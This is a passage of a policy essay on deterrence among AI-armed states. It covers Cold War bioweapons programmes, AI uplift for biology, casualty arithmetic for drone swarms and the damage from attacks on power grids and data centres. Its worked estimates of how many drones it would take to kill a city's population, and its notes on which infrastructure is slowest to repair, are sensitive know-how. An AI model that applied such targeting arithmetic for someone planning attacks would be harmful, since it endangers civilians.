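The announcement did not mention another reason. Biological weapons are cheap, and a country that is far ahead in expensive weapons has no interest in showing others that cheap ones work. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had known Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, at Harvard, put this argument to officials. According to Koblentz, a 1969 United Nations study estimated that causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre cost $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological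 ones. Nobody knows how these figures were calculated, so they are better evidence of what people believed in 1969 than of real costs. But later experience supports the general point. In 1991 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the cost of Iraq's whole biological programme at $100–200 million, while Iraq spent billions trying to make a nuclear weapon.

The stated reasons were sufficient, so it is hard to say how much the unstated one counted, but it does explain why Washington wanted other countries to follow. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone, although negotiators had until then always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972,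 as the United States was finishing the destruction of its stocks.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders, by contrast, secretly decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a much larger biological weapons programme than the one the country had run since about 1928, and to use genetic engineering in it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants, which worked under civilian cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* says the programme's capabilities far exceeded those of any other known programme. Western governments learned its full extent only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

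The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so its decision to build biological weapons needs explaining. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, pieces together the reasons from interviews with scientists from the programme. They had no access to the highest-level decisions, and the documents are still secret, so the account is partly inference.

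The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who directed the military programme, pushed the idea. Ovchinnikov, who had access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West after the state had suppressed genetics for decades, and he saw weapons as the way to get money. He reportedly said that the party's Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Smirnov had to overcome opposition from colleagues who thought biological weapons were ineffective and, given the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength, unnecessary. Similar reasoning had led the United States to end its programme.

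Smirnov's side probably won by arguing that the Americans had lied. Soviet intelligence agencies often exaggerated American capabilities, and few officials could check their claims. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, KGB officers told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which concludes that this false belief at least led Moscow to produce more anthrax.

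A state may build a weapon out of fear because it wrongly thinks the other side has one, but that weapon does not restrain anyone. To deter the United States, Moscow would have had to let Washington know about the programme. The Soviet Union had come close to such a disclosure in 1938, when Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, said in a speech that if enemies used gas or bacteria, the country was "fully prepared" to use them too, on the aggressor's own soil. Civilian leaders in the Kremlin thought the remark a gross indiscretion, because it contradicted their claim that only capitalist states had such weapons.

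Soviet strategists seem to have given pathogens little place in their plans for deterring the West. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners and weapons analysts at length, and Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two resulting volumes. Extreme secrecy explains much of this omission, since the programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons and most of those planners probably knew nothing about it. If so, they could not have given these weapons much part in their strategy. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who defected in 1992, said the military would use contagious agents against distant enemies in a total war. Such attacks would have added to the destruction after nuclear deterrence had failed.

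Zilinskas suggests that one purpose of the Soviet programme, defending the border with China, was closer to deterrence. Soviet and Chinese troops fought there in 1969, and Soviet planners worried about how to hold a 4,300-kilometre frontier against such a populous country. Nuclear weapons carried large political risks there. No document shows that the border drove the decision to build biological weapons, but the suggestion fits the American interest of the early 1960s in weapons for wars below the nuclear level.

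### Current allegations

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had violated the treaty. Under Vladimir Putin, senior Russian officials have gone back to saying the programme was purely defensive. The treaty offers no way to settle the matter, because its 189 members have no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

The main public accusations come from the US State Department's annual report on arms control. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the 2025 edition states that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the same edition raises concerns about research in Russia and Iran. It also accuses China's military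 of continuing biological and toxin research with possible military uses, partly with the help of AI. This charge is weaker than the one against North Korea because much research on dangerous pathogens also serves defence or public health.

The accused governments reject such findings. In 2021 Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed that year's report as "information noise" without conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The State Department publishes its conclusions but little of the intelligence behind them, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

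Russia makes accusations of its own, and Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports the latest. In May 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced an investigation into past American funding of 120 laboratories abroad, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. In June Russia's defence ministry claimed that documents from Gabbard's office supported its charge that laboratories in Ukraine had done military work. It cited a map of laboratories that had studied the pathogens that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories also study these diseases, so the map does not show that anyone was making weapons.

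The same caution applies to Russia. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that Russian officials gave conflicting accounts in October after an employee of a plague research institute died. Russia keeps such institutes closed to outsiders, and some once worked for the Soviet programme. The conflicting accounts do not show what the institute was doing, but they give suspicious governments another reason to assume the worst, as Soviet officials did about the United States in 1972.

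### What AI changes

AI companies have become worried that their models could help more people acquire biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such a weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the best models gave better advice on laboratory problems than scientists with doctorates.

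Good advice is not enough to make someone a good laboratory worker. In a summer 2025 trial, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core series, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. This is the best direct evidence on novices, but newer models are much stronger than those in the trial.

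States can hire trained scientists, so help for novices matters less to them. But AI could make a state programme cheaper and easier to hide if it lets a small team do the work of a large one. The Soviet Union needed dozens of institutes and still hid them from the West for years. More governments would also be able to afford a programme, which the United States had tried to avoid in 1969. Two AI-armed great powers gain less, because either could have built such weapons without AI. The main change for them is that each will find it harder to be confident that the other has not built them.

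NTI argues that AI might also give users more control over a pathogen. That would address Nixon's stated objection. The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that AI tools could design simple biological components but not an entirely new virus, mainly for lack of data. Within six months, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University had used AI to design complete, working viruses, though these infect only bacteria. Researchers who can design a virus that works in a dish are still far from being able to predict what one would do to a city.

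Much of the uncertainty in the casualty estimates comes from the weather and from how people behave, so no change to a pathogen would remove it. Better models could reduce some of it, but mainly for an attacker who can choose which day to strike, not for a retaliator.

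## How much damage drone swarms could do

Unlike a contagious pathogen, drones do not multiply after release, so forecasts of the damage they could do to a city depend on estimates of how many a state can make, how many get past the defences and how many people each one kills.

### Swarms and drones en masse

Kallenborn distinguishes drone swarms, whose members exchange information and adjust to one another, from "drones en masse", which fly together but follow human instructions, given live or written in advance. A swarm can rearrange itself after losses or send some members ahead to look for targets. Drones en masse cannot, but they are easier to build and have no links between drones for an enemy to jam.

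Many large drone displays use drones en masse rather than swarms. In a Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn cites the chip company Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, as a sign of how easily swarms could grow. But drones in light shows generally follow flight paths written in advance, so they don't meet his own definition of a swarm. Military swarms have been smaller, such as the 103 tiny drones the United States tested in 2017. According to *A Plague on the Horizon* (Kallenborn, 2024), Israel became the first state to use a swarm in combat in May 2021, to find Hamas fighters for other weapons to strike.

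Large numbers of drones push armies towards autonomy because people cannot keep track of them all. Each extra drone adds another set of sensors to watch and another aircraft to keep from colliding with the rest. Giving every attack drone its own operator would be unworkable for a force of tens of thousands, and would cancel the savings that make drones attractive. When he led the US Army's Futures Command, General John Murray imagined drones communicating with one another as they flew in changing formations, and said, "There is no human who will be able to keep up with that."

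An autonomous swarm reacts faster than one controlled by people, and an enemy cannot stop it by killing its operator. It is bad at distinguishing civilians from combatants, but this restrains a government that wants to fight lawfully much more than one that wants to threaten a city.

### The claim that harm scales with numbers

The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who created the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* about tiny killer drones, argued that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". Kallenborn likewise argued that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties if its owner adds enough drones. That is true, but enough bullets could also pass any such threshold. Deterrence depends on how many drones it takes to do a given amount of harm.

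A fictional manufacturer in *Slaughterbots* claims that $25 million of drones can wipe out half a city. At $100 each, that is 250,000 drones, and every one would have to kill someone to wipe out half of a city of 500,000.

The $100 price comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose more careful estimate appears in a book chapter on military AI by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke. Aguirre assumed that half the drones would succeed and that getting them to their targets would double the cost, so causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Estimates of the cost of a North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be somewhat, but not dramatically, less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction.

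### A worked estimate

The simplest model multiplies three numbers:

deaths = drones launched × leakage × deaths per arrival

If 10 percent of drones get through defenses and each of those kills half a person on average, one person dies for every 20 drones launched. Killing a fifth of a city of 5 million people, or one million, would take 20 million drones. Killing a fifth of a country of 340 million, about the population of the United States, would mean killing 68 million people, the lower end of McNamara's later yardstick, and would take about 1.4 billion drones.

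These inputs are illustrative, and changing them changes the result greatly. The table holds deaths per arrival at 0.5 and varies the leakage.

| Leakage | Drones to kill a fifth of a city of 5 million | Drones to kill a fifth of a country of 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 13.6 billion |
| 10% | 20 million | 1.4 billion |
| 25% | 8 million | 540 million |
| 100% (no defence) | 2 million | 136 million |

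The model multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them has the same effect. Leakage matters most because it is the least certain. It could be close to 100 percent in an undefended city and perhaps 1 percent in a very well defended one, a hundredfold range. Deaths per arrival might range from 0.1 to 1, and using 0.1 would multiply every number in the table by five.

A fixed leakage rate is also unrealistic, because defenders can run out of interceptors. Suppose a city's defences can stop only one million drones. An attacker who launches one million gets none through, but one who launches three million gets two million through. At 0.5 deaths each, those two million kill a million people. At a steady 10 percent leakage, killing that many would take 20 million drones. A defence that works well against today's attacks could therefore fail suddenly against a much larger one.

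Deaths per arrival would probably fall as an attack went on, since people in the open would die or take shelter early. Assuming a constant rate would be a mistake similar to the one British planners made between the wars, when they applied 50 casualties per ton to ever larger forecasts of bombing. With drones, the two errors would skew the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has the data to say which is larger.

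### What factories make now

In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). At 10 million a year, Ukraine would need two years to build enough drones for the illustrative attack on a city and about 136 years for the attack on a country. Even against a country with no defences, the attack would take nearly 14 years of Ukraine's entire output.

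Most of those drones could not reach a distant city. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) puts Ukraine's output of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, at 8 to 9 million this year. Armies use them mainly near the front. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts average output of long-range drones at 300 a day, or about 110,000 a year. The planned 1,000 a day would come to 365,000 a year, and reaching 20 million at that pace would take about 55 years.

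Russia's launches give a rough idea of how many long-range drones it produces. It fired about 6,500 attack drones of its main type in October 2026, a rate of about 78,000 a year. It is also expanding production. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes new assembly buildings at Alabuga in Tatarstan and materials arriving from China.

China's capacity to make drones matters more than its current use of them. Chinese companies dominate the world market for consumer drones, which had sales of about 5 million in 2020 and which forecasters expected to reach 9.6 million by 2030. Maas and colleagues thought that attacks killing more than a million people might become possible if commercial supply chains switched entirely to weapons, but considered this unlikely in the near term. They relied partly on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 82,000 military drones over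 the following decade. Ukraine alone now makes more than 100 times that number every year, so the argument that limited production makes such attacks unlikely is now much weaker.

Automated factories could further weaken the limit on production. A state that made 10 million drones a year and doubled its output every year would reach 1.4 billion a year in about seven years. The world already makes more than a billion smartphones a year, so that number is not physically absurd. But factories without workers would still need motors, batteries and raw materials, and the smartphone industry took decades to build. A rival would also have years to notice the build-up and respond.

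### The record in Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on leakage, the share of drones that get past air defences. According to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, a leakage of 25 percent. Choussat's figure that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets implies the same leakage.

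Ukraine stopped 89 percent of the ordinary Shaheds but only 66 percent of the newer jet-powered ones, so a jet-powered drone was about three times as likely to get through. Jet-powered drones made up roughly three-fifths of the total. Russia had launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, after Ukraine learned to shoot down the slower Shaheds with cheap interceptor drones.

Ukraine then got better at shooting down jet-powered drones. In one week in late November, it stopped 77 percent of them and 91 percent of other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). In early December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate for jet-powered drones at 80 percent, but he still called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). A planner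 who used the October figure for jet-powered drones would already overestimate the damage by more than half.

All these rates come from a government at war, and claims from both sides should be read with caution. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a monthly compilation of official claims, lists 6,421 Russian drones launched in November and 5,284 downed. It also lists more Russian missiles downed than launched, which cannot be right. Russia claimed to have shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones that month, far more than Ukraine's August output of long-range drones would have allowed. Either production had risen, Russia was also counting smaller drones, or the claim was inflated. Russia does not publish how many drones got through.

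Civilian deaths in Ukraine have been low relative to the number of weapons used. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) verified 372 civilian deaths in October, 177 of them from long-range drones and missiles. Even if drones had caused all 177, that would be about one death for every nine Shaheds that Ukraine failed to shoot down. At that rate, killing a million people would take about 37 million drones if the same share got through as in October.

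Short-range drones killed 68 civilians in a month when Ukraine stopped more than 43,000 small battlefield drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) gives a UN figure of almost 18,000 civilians killed by all weapons over the whole war. That toll is terrible, but it is less than 0.1 percent of Ukraine's pre-war population.

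Choussat notes that during the 2026 Iran war, the United States was spending millions of dollars over the Strait of Hormuz to intercept drones that cost tens of thousands each. A defender can shoot down nearly every drone and still spend more than the attacker. Kallenborn thinks cheap drones can help an attacker even when few get through, because each missile fired at them is one fewer for use against aircraft or ballistic missiles.

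Neither campaign shows much about what a swarm built to kill civilians could do. Russia has aimed its long-range drones largely at power stations, transport and other infrastructure, and each carries one large warhead along a route that defenders can often track. Most small drones target soldiers. Choussat estimates that drones cause 80 percent of all casualties in the war, so the low civilian toll reflects the choice of targets more than any limit on the weapon. An attacker who targeted civilians would expect far more deaths from each drone that got through.

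The comparison with Ukraine could also understate the damage, because Ukrainians have had years to build shelters, warning systems and layered defences, and a city at peace would have little of this on the first day of a war. However, Russia borders Ukraine, while two AI-armed states on opposite sides of an ocean would have to carry their drones much further, and Kallenborn points out that whatever carries them is itself a target. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* argues that short range would mostly limit such attacks to towns near a border or coast. Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web shows that distance does not fully protect a target, but it involved dozens of drones rather than millions.

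### A siege instead of a massacre

Choussat thinks the weeks after the first attack on a besieged city would be much worse than the attack itself, because most of the people trapped indoors would have no stocks of food. His scenario therefore does not depend on one death for every few drones that arrive. The attacker would need enough drones to keep people indoors, which could be far fewer than it would take to kill them one by one.

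A drone siege is a more plausible route to mass harm than killing people one by one, but it also has weaknesses. It lasts only as long as enough drones still have power. Soldiers could clear streets one at a time, and a government would have strong reason to organise convoys. Choussat's scenario is cause for serious concern, but he doesn't estimate how many drones a siege would take or how quickly defenders could break it.

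Straub (2016), in *Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned vehicles and programs*, discussed a related idea, a deterrent that its owner could not recall after launch. He compared it with mutual assured destruction and with the Japanese holdouts, soldiers who kept fighting for years after Japan surrendered in 1945. Such a weapon might deter an enemy because killing the leaders who launched it, or forcing them to surrender, would not stop it.

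However, a swarm that nobody can recall would be a poor tool for ending a war. In Schelling's account, the power to hurt works because the victim can still save something by giving in, and a government gains nothing by giving in to an attack that the enemy cannot call off. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled either, but each one finishes its flight in under an hour, while a swarm might go on killing after both governments wanted peace.

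### Cities at risk

Kallenborn has written that swarms could match the destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not that of most larger nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people. On the illustrative figures, killing as many would take 2.8 million drones, about three and a half months of Ukraine's present output. A large industrial state could build that many, but the drones would also have to reach the right place and find their targets.

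A threat of that size could weigh heavily on a government, as the fear of bombing did in 1938. On these assumptions, it would take 12 million drones to cause the 600,000 deaths that Britain expected then. Two AI-armed states could therefore plausibly hold some of each other's cities at risk within a few years, particularly if they are neighbours. Better counter-drone technology might remove that ability.

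Killing a fifth of a large country's population would take more than a hundred million drones, even if none were shot down. The attacker would have to find people across thousands of towns, most of them far from any border. McNamara's planners needed only a few hundred nuclear warheads for the same task because each warhead could kill far more people than a drone can. A drone attack on the population would also leave most factories and power stations standing unless the attacker sent other drones to destroy them.

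## How much damage attacks on infrastructure and industry could do

A state could cripple an enemy's economy by attacking the power stations, waterworks, factories and data centres its workers depend on, without needing to kill the workers themselves. It could use missiles, drones, saboteurs or malicious software, which differ mainly in how long they leave people without a service. Engineers can switch a substation back on after malware shuts it off, but they have to rebuild one that a missile has destroyed.

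### Why repair time decides the damage

A rough measure of the harm is

loss = share of supply lost × days until repair

A city that loses 30 percent of its power for 200 days loses 60 days' supply, 240 times as much as a city that loses all its power for six hours. This ratio understates the harm from long blackouts, because people live on reserves at first and the harm rises steeply once those run out. Phone masts have batteries that last for hours, hospitals have generator fuel for a few days, and water tanks drain slowly.

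Services also depend on each other. Some gas pipelines use electric pumps, and many power stations burn gas delivered by pipeline. Repair crews need fuel and working phones. If a whole grid goes dark, engineers must begin with the few power stations that can start without outside electricity and reconnect the rest in stages.

The slowest repairs involve large transformers, which can weigh hundreds of tons and are built to order. By 2024, American buyers were waiting more than two years for a transformer on average, and up to four years for the largest. If an attack destroyed 30 large transformers and the country had ten spares, the other 20 sites would have to wait for new ones to be built or rely on whatever power engineers could reroute to them.

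Most grids can reroute a good deal of power. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power and finished the repairs in 27 days. To cause a long blackout, an attacker has to destroy more equipment than spares and rerouting can make up for, and may have to keep attacking while crews make repairs.

### Estimates of a long blackout

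The best-known estimate of the damage from a cyberattack comes from *Business Blackout*, a report by Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In its scenario, attackers damage 50 of the nearly 700 generators that supply the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. The attack costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. A trillion dollars was about 6 percent of a year's American output. According to Fortune (2015), the blackout lasts about four days, and the most extreme version assumes twice as many damaged generators.

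| Blackout | Cause | People without power | Time to restore | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Canada, 2003 | Accident | 50 million | Up to four days in parts of the US | $4–10 billion in the US |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane | 3.3 million | Nearly 11 months for the last homes | 2,975 deaths from the hurricane and its aftermath |
| Lloyd's scenario | Cyberattack | 93 million | About four days | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |

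The scenario affects fewer than twice as many people as the 2003 blackout and lasts about as long, but costs at least 24 times as much. Damaged generators would explain part of the difference, because the 2003 blackout left most equipment intact. The rest depends on assumptions about how far the disruption spreads through trade and industry.

Much more frightening figures come from the American debate about electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can destroy electrical equipment. They are relevant here because they describe the effects of a year without power, whatever the cause. Power Magazine reports that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that two-thirds of Americans would die within about a year by one estimate and 90 percent by another.

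The estimate that 90 percent of the population would die within a year has a weak basis. According to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, which supports the warnings, a congressman raised the figure at a 2008 hearing after reading a novel in which that happens. The chairman of the official commission on the threat accepted it as plausible, but nobody has published a model that produces it.

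The deaths in Puerto Rico came to about 0.09 percent of the population, a thousandth of the share in the novel, although many people there had no power for months. But the mainland sent Puerto Rico fuel, food and generators, and a country blacked out from coast to coast would get less help. In a 2012 study of terrorism against the grid, the US National Research Council expected a well-planned attack to black out large regions for weeks or months. It thought this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and, in extreme weather, kill hundreds or thousands of people, which is closer to the effects of real blackouts than the novel is.

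### What malware has done to machines

The Stuxnet worm is still the clearest case of software destroying industrial equipment. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz while showing their operators normal readings, and Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines around the end of 2009. The plant recovered within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet was built to cause hidden wear over a long period, so it is weak evidence of the most damage malware could do in a single attack.

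On 23 December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored power within one to six hours. A year later, malware shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. Even if every customer in the 2015 attack had lost power for six hours, the loss would have been thousands of times smaller than in the Lloyd's scenario.

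The hackers tried again after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine stopped one attack on its grid that April. In October, another attack caused a local blackout on the same day as a wave of missile strikes. The missiles did far more damage.

Microsoft and several Western governments exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public utility in Massachusetts. The group has so far caused no blackout.

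US agencies concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to China, was pre-positioning, or gaining hidden access in peacetime for use in a later conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. China denies involvement. The group mostly entered office networks, from which it might have reached the controls of physical equipment. Outsiders cannot tell how much it could have switched off, or for how long. The intrusions are therefore good evidence that a rival can reach many American utilities at once, but they reveal little about how much damage it could do there.

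### What bombs have done to power grids

Missiles and drones have damaged Ukraine's power system far more than malware has. Russia began its missile and drone campaign against the system in October 2022. The International Energy Agency estimated in September 2024 that Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to destruction, damage and occupation. McNamara's first criterion for assured destruction included the loss of two-thirds of Soviet industry, and Ukraine had lost a similar share of the generating capacity that nearly all its industry needs.

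Ukraine did not collapse or surrender. It had joined its grid to the rest of Europe's three weeks into the invasion and could import electricity, while allies sent spare equipment. Russia did not destroy the nuclear reactors that Ukraine still controlled, which supplied more than half of Ukraine's power. Households lived with scheduled blackouts, and businesses bought generators. The economy shrank by about 29 percent in 2022, mostly because of the invasion itself, but grew by more than 5 percent in 2023.

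In the first weeks of the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft shut down most of Iraq's electricity supply, which stopped water pumps and sewage plants. Using a household survey, researchers estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the next year that about 47,000 more young children than normal died between January and August 1991. The estimate includes the effects of trade sanctions and of the uprisings that followed the war, so the loss of power explains only part of it. Still, the case shows that destroying infrastructure can kill many more people through dirty water and disease than the bombs kill directly. A government that cared about those deaths would count them as severe damage, but Saddam Hussein gave up Kuwait only when an army drove his forces out.

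### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Attacks on infrastructure reached the data centres that run AI during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. At first AWS said only that "objects" had struck one of the UAE sites and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The next day it confirmed that the objects were drones and reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting.

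Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit Amazon for supporting the American military. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using those buildings. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. RUSI counts the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, whereas The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* places them in a pattern that began with Russia's attacks on Ukrainian digital infrastructure in 2022.

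The first disruption was sharp but short. Mobile services at banks including Emirates NBD failed intermittently, and the taxi and delivery company Careem was fully working again after 48 hours (Inverarity, 2026, *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*). AWS told customers to move their work to other parts of the world. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three physically separate zones, so that others can take over when one data centre fails (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

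Repeated strikes overwhelmed that design in Bahrain. Drone activity disrupted the region again in late March, and around the start of April an Iranian attack set fire to a company's site there. The interior ministry did not name the company, but the *Financial Times* reported damage to Amazon's operations (Pattanaik 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). With a second zone down, the whole region went offline.

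Some of Iran's claims are doubtful. In early April the Guards said they had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which the city's government denied. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reports that Bahrain did confirm a hit on Batelco, an AWS partner. On 21 July Iran fired missiles at the Amazon site in Bahrain. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), the Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" its central infrastructure in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. AWS did not confirm the attack. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, cites satellite images that showed extensive damage and lists at least five data centres attacked by the two sides, including one in Iran that the United States hit.

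AWS grew less hopeful about repairs. On 30 April it strongly recommended that customers in the UAE move everything they could still reach and restore the rest from backups elsewhere. It suspended billing and expected repairs to take several months, Tom's Hardware reported in *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027 (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved their work to other regions.

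Iran's strikes closed a cloud region for at least half a year and destroyed some data permanently. The harm to Gulf society was much smaller because the work moved abroad. The strikes did not stop the American attacks on Iran, so the Guards were still retaliating in July. The strikes may have done more damage to the Gulf's ambitions in AI. OpenAI had not signed a lease for its planned share of a giant UAE data centre more than a year after announcing it, and the UAE was considering building underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

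Two AI-armed great powers might find it harder to move computing work to other data centres after an attack. Bahrain is a small customer of a global company, but an attack on a large share of American or Chinese data centres would displace far more work and leave far fewer buildings to take it. Mike Chapple, an information-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several data centres in one zone could leave too little capacity for the remaining work. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes an AWS partner who describes AI computing capacity as already scarce. A government would also not want to run its military AI on a neighbouring country's machines.

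### The sceptics' case

Several scholars concluded more than a decade ago that cyberwar was overrated, and the record since has mostly supported them. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, be a means to an end and have a political purpose. No known cyberattack had met all three conditions, so Rid classed such attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. This is partly an argument about definitions, and a long enough blackout could kill people even if it didn't count as war.

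Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) argues that a blackout gives the attacker a temporary advantage, which it has to turn into a lasting gain, for example by invading while the power is out. Otherwise the victim makes repairs and may retaliate. Gartzke therefore expected cyberattacks to help states that were already strong, and to settle few conflicts on their own.

Jon Lindsay drew a similar lesson from Stuxnet in an article the same year. The attack needed detailed intelligence about one plant and the resources of a powerful state, and it only modestly delayed Iran's uranium enrichment. If that is typical, a cyberattack on a whole country's industry would be very expensive, because the attacker would have to study thousands of sites.

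Gartzke's argument is stronger against using cyberattacks to win a war than against using them as punishment. A government that only wants to deter an invasion need not gain anything from a blackout, as long as the invader expects it to do enough harm. But a blackout that lasts a few hours adds little to *C*. If an invader values a province at 10 units and expects a day without power to do two units of harm, even certain retaliation will not deter it.

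Longer outages may not be enough to force a country to quit a war either. Ukraine kept fighting after losing most of its generating capacity, and Germany kept producing arms while its cities were bombed. These cases are better evidence about forcing an enemy to quit than about deterring one from starting, because people already at war will put up with hardships that might have stopped them beforehand. British fears in 1938 show that the prospect of bombing can affect decisions more than the experience of it.

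### What automation changes

One objection to the sceptics is that their evidence comes from societies that could still run infrastructure by hand. Ukraine restored power quickly after the 2015 cyberattack on its grid because its substations had manual switches and its power companies had staff who knew how to use them. A more automated grid might lack both the switches and the staff.

In September 2025 a cyberattack by criminals forced the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for about five weeks. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers. The company could not run its plants without the computers that ordered parts and tracked vehicles, so the attackers could stop production without breaking any machines.

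The cost was under 0.1 percent of Britain's annual output. Stopping a hundred companies of that size at once might cost several percent, less than the Covid lockdowns did, but recovery would be slower if they all needed the same specialists.

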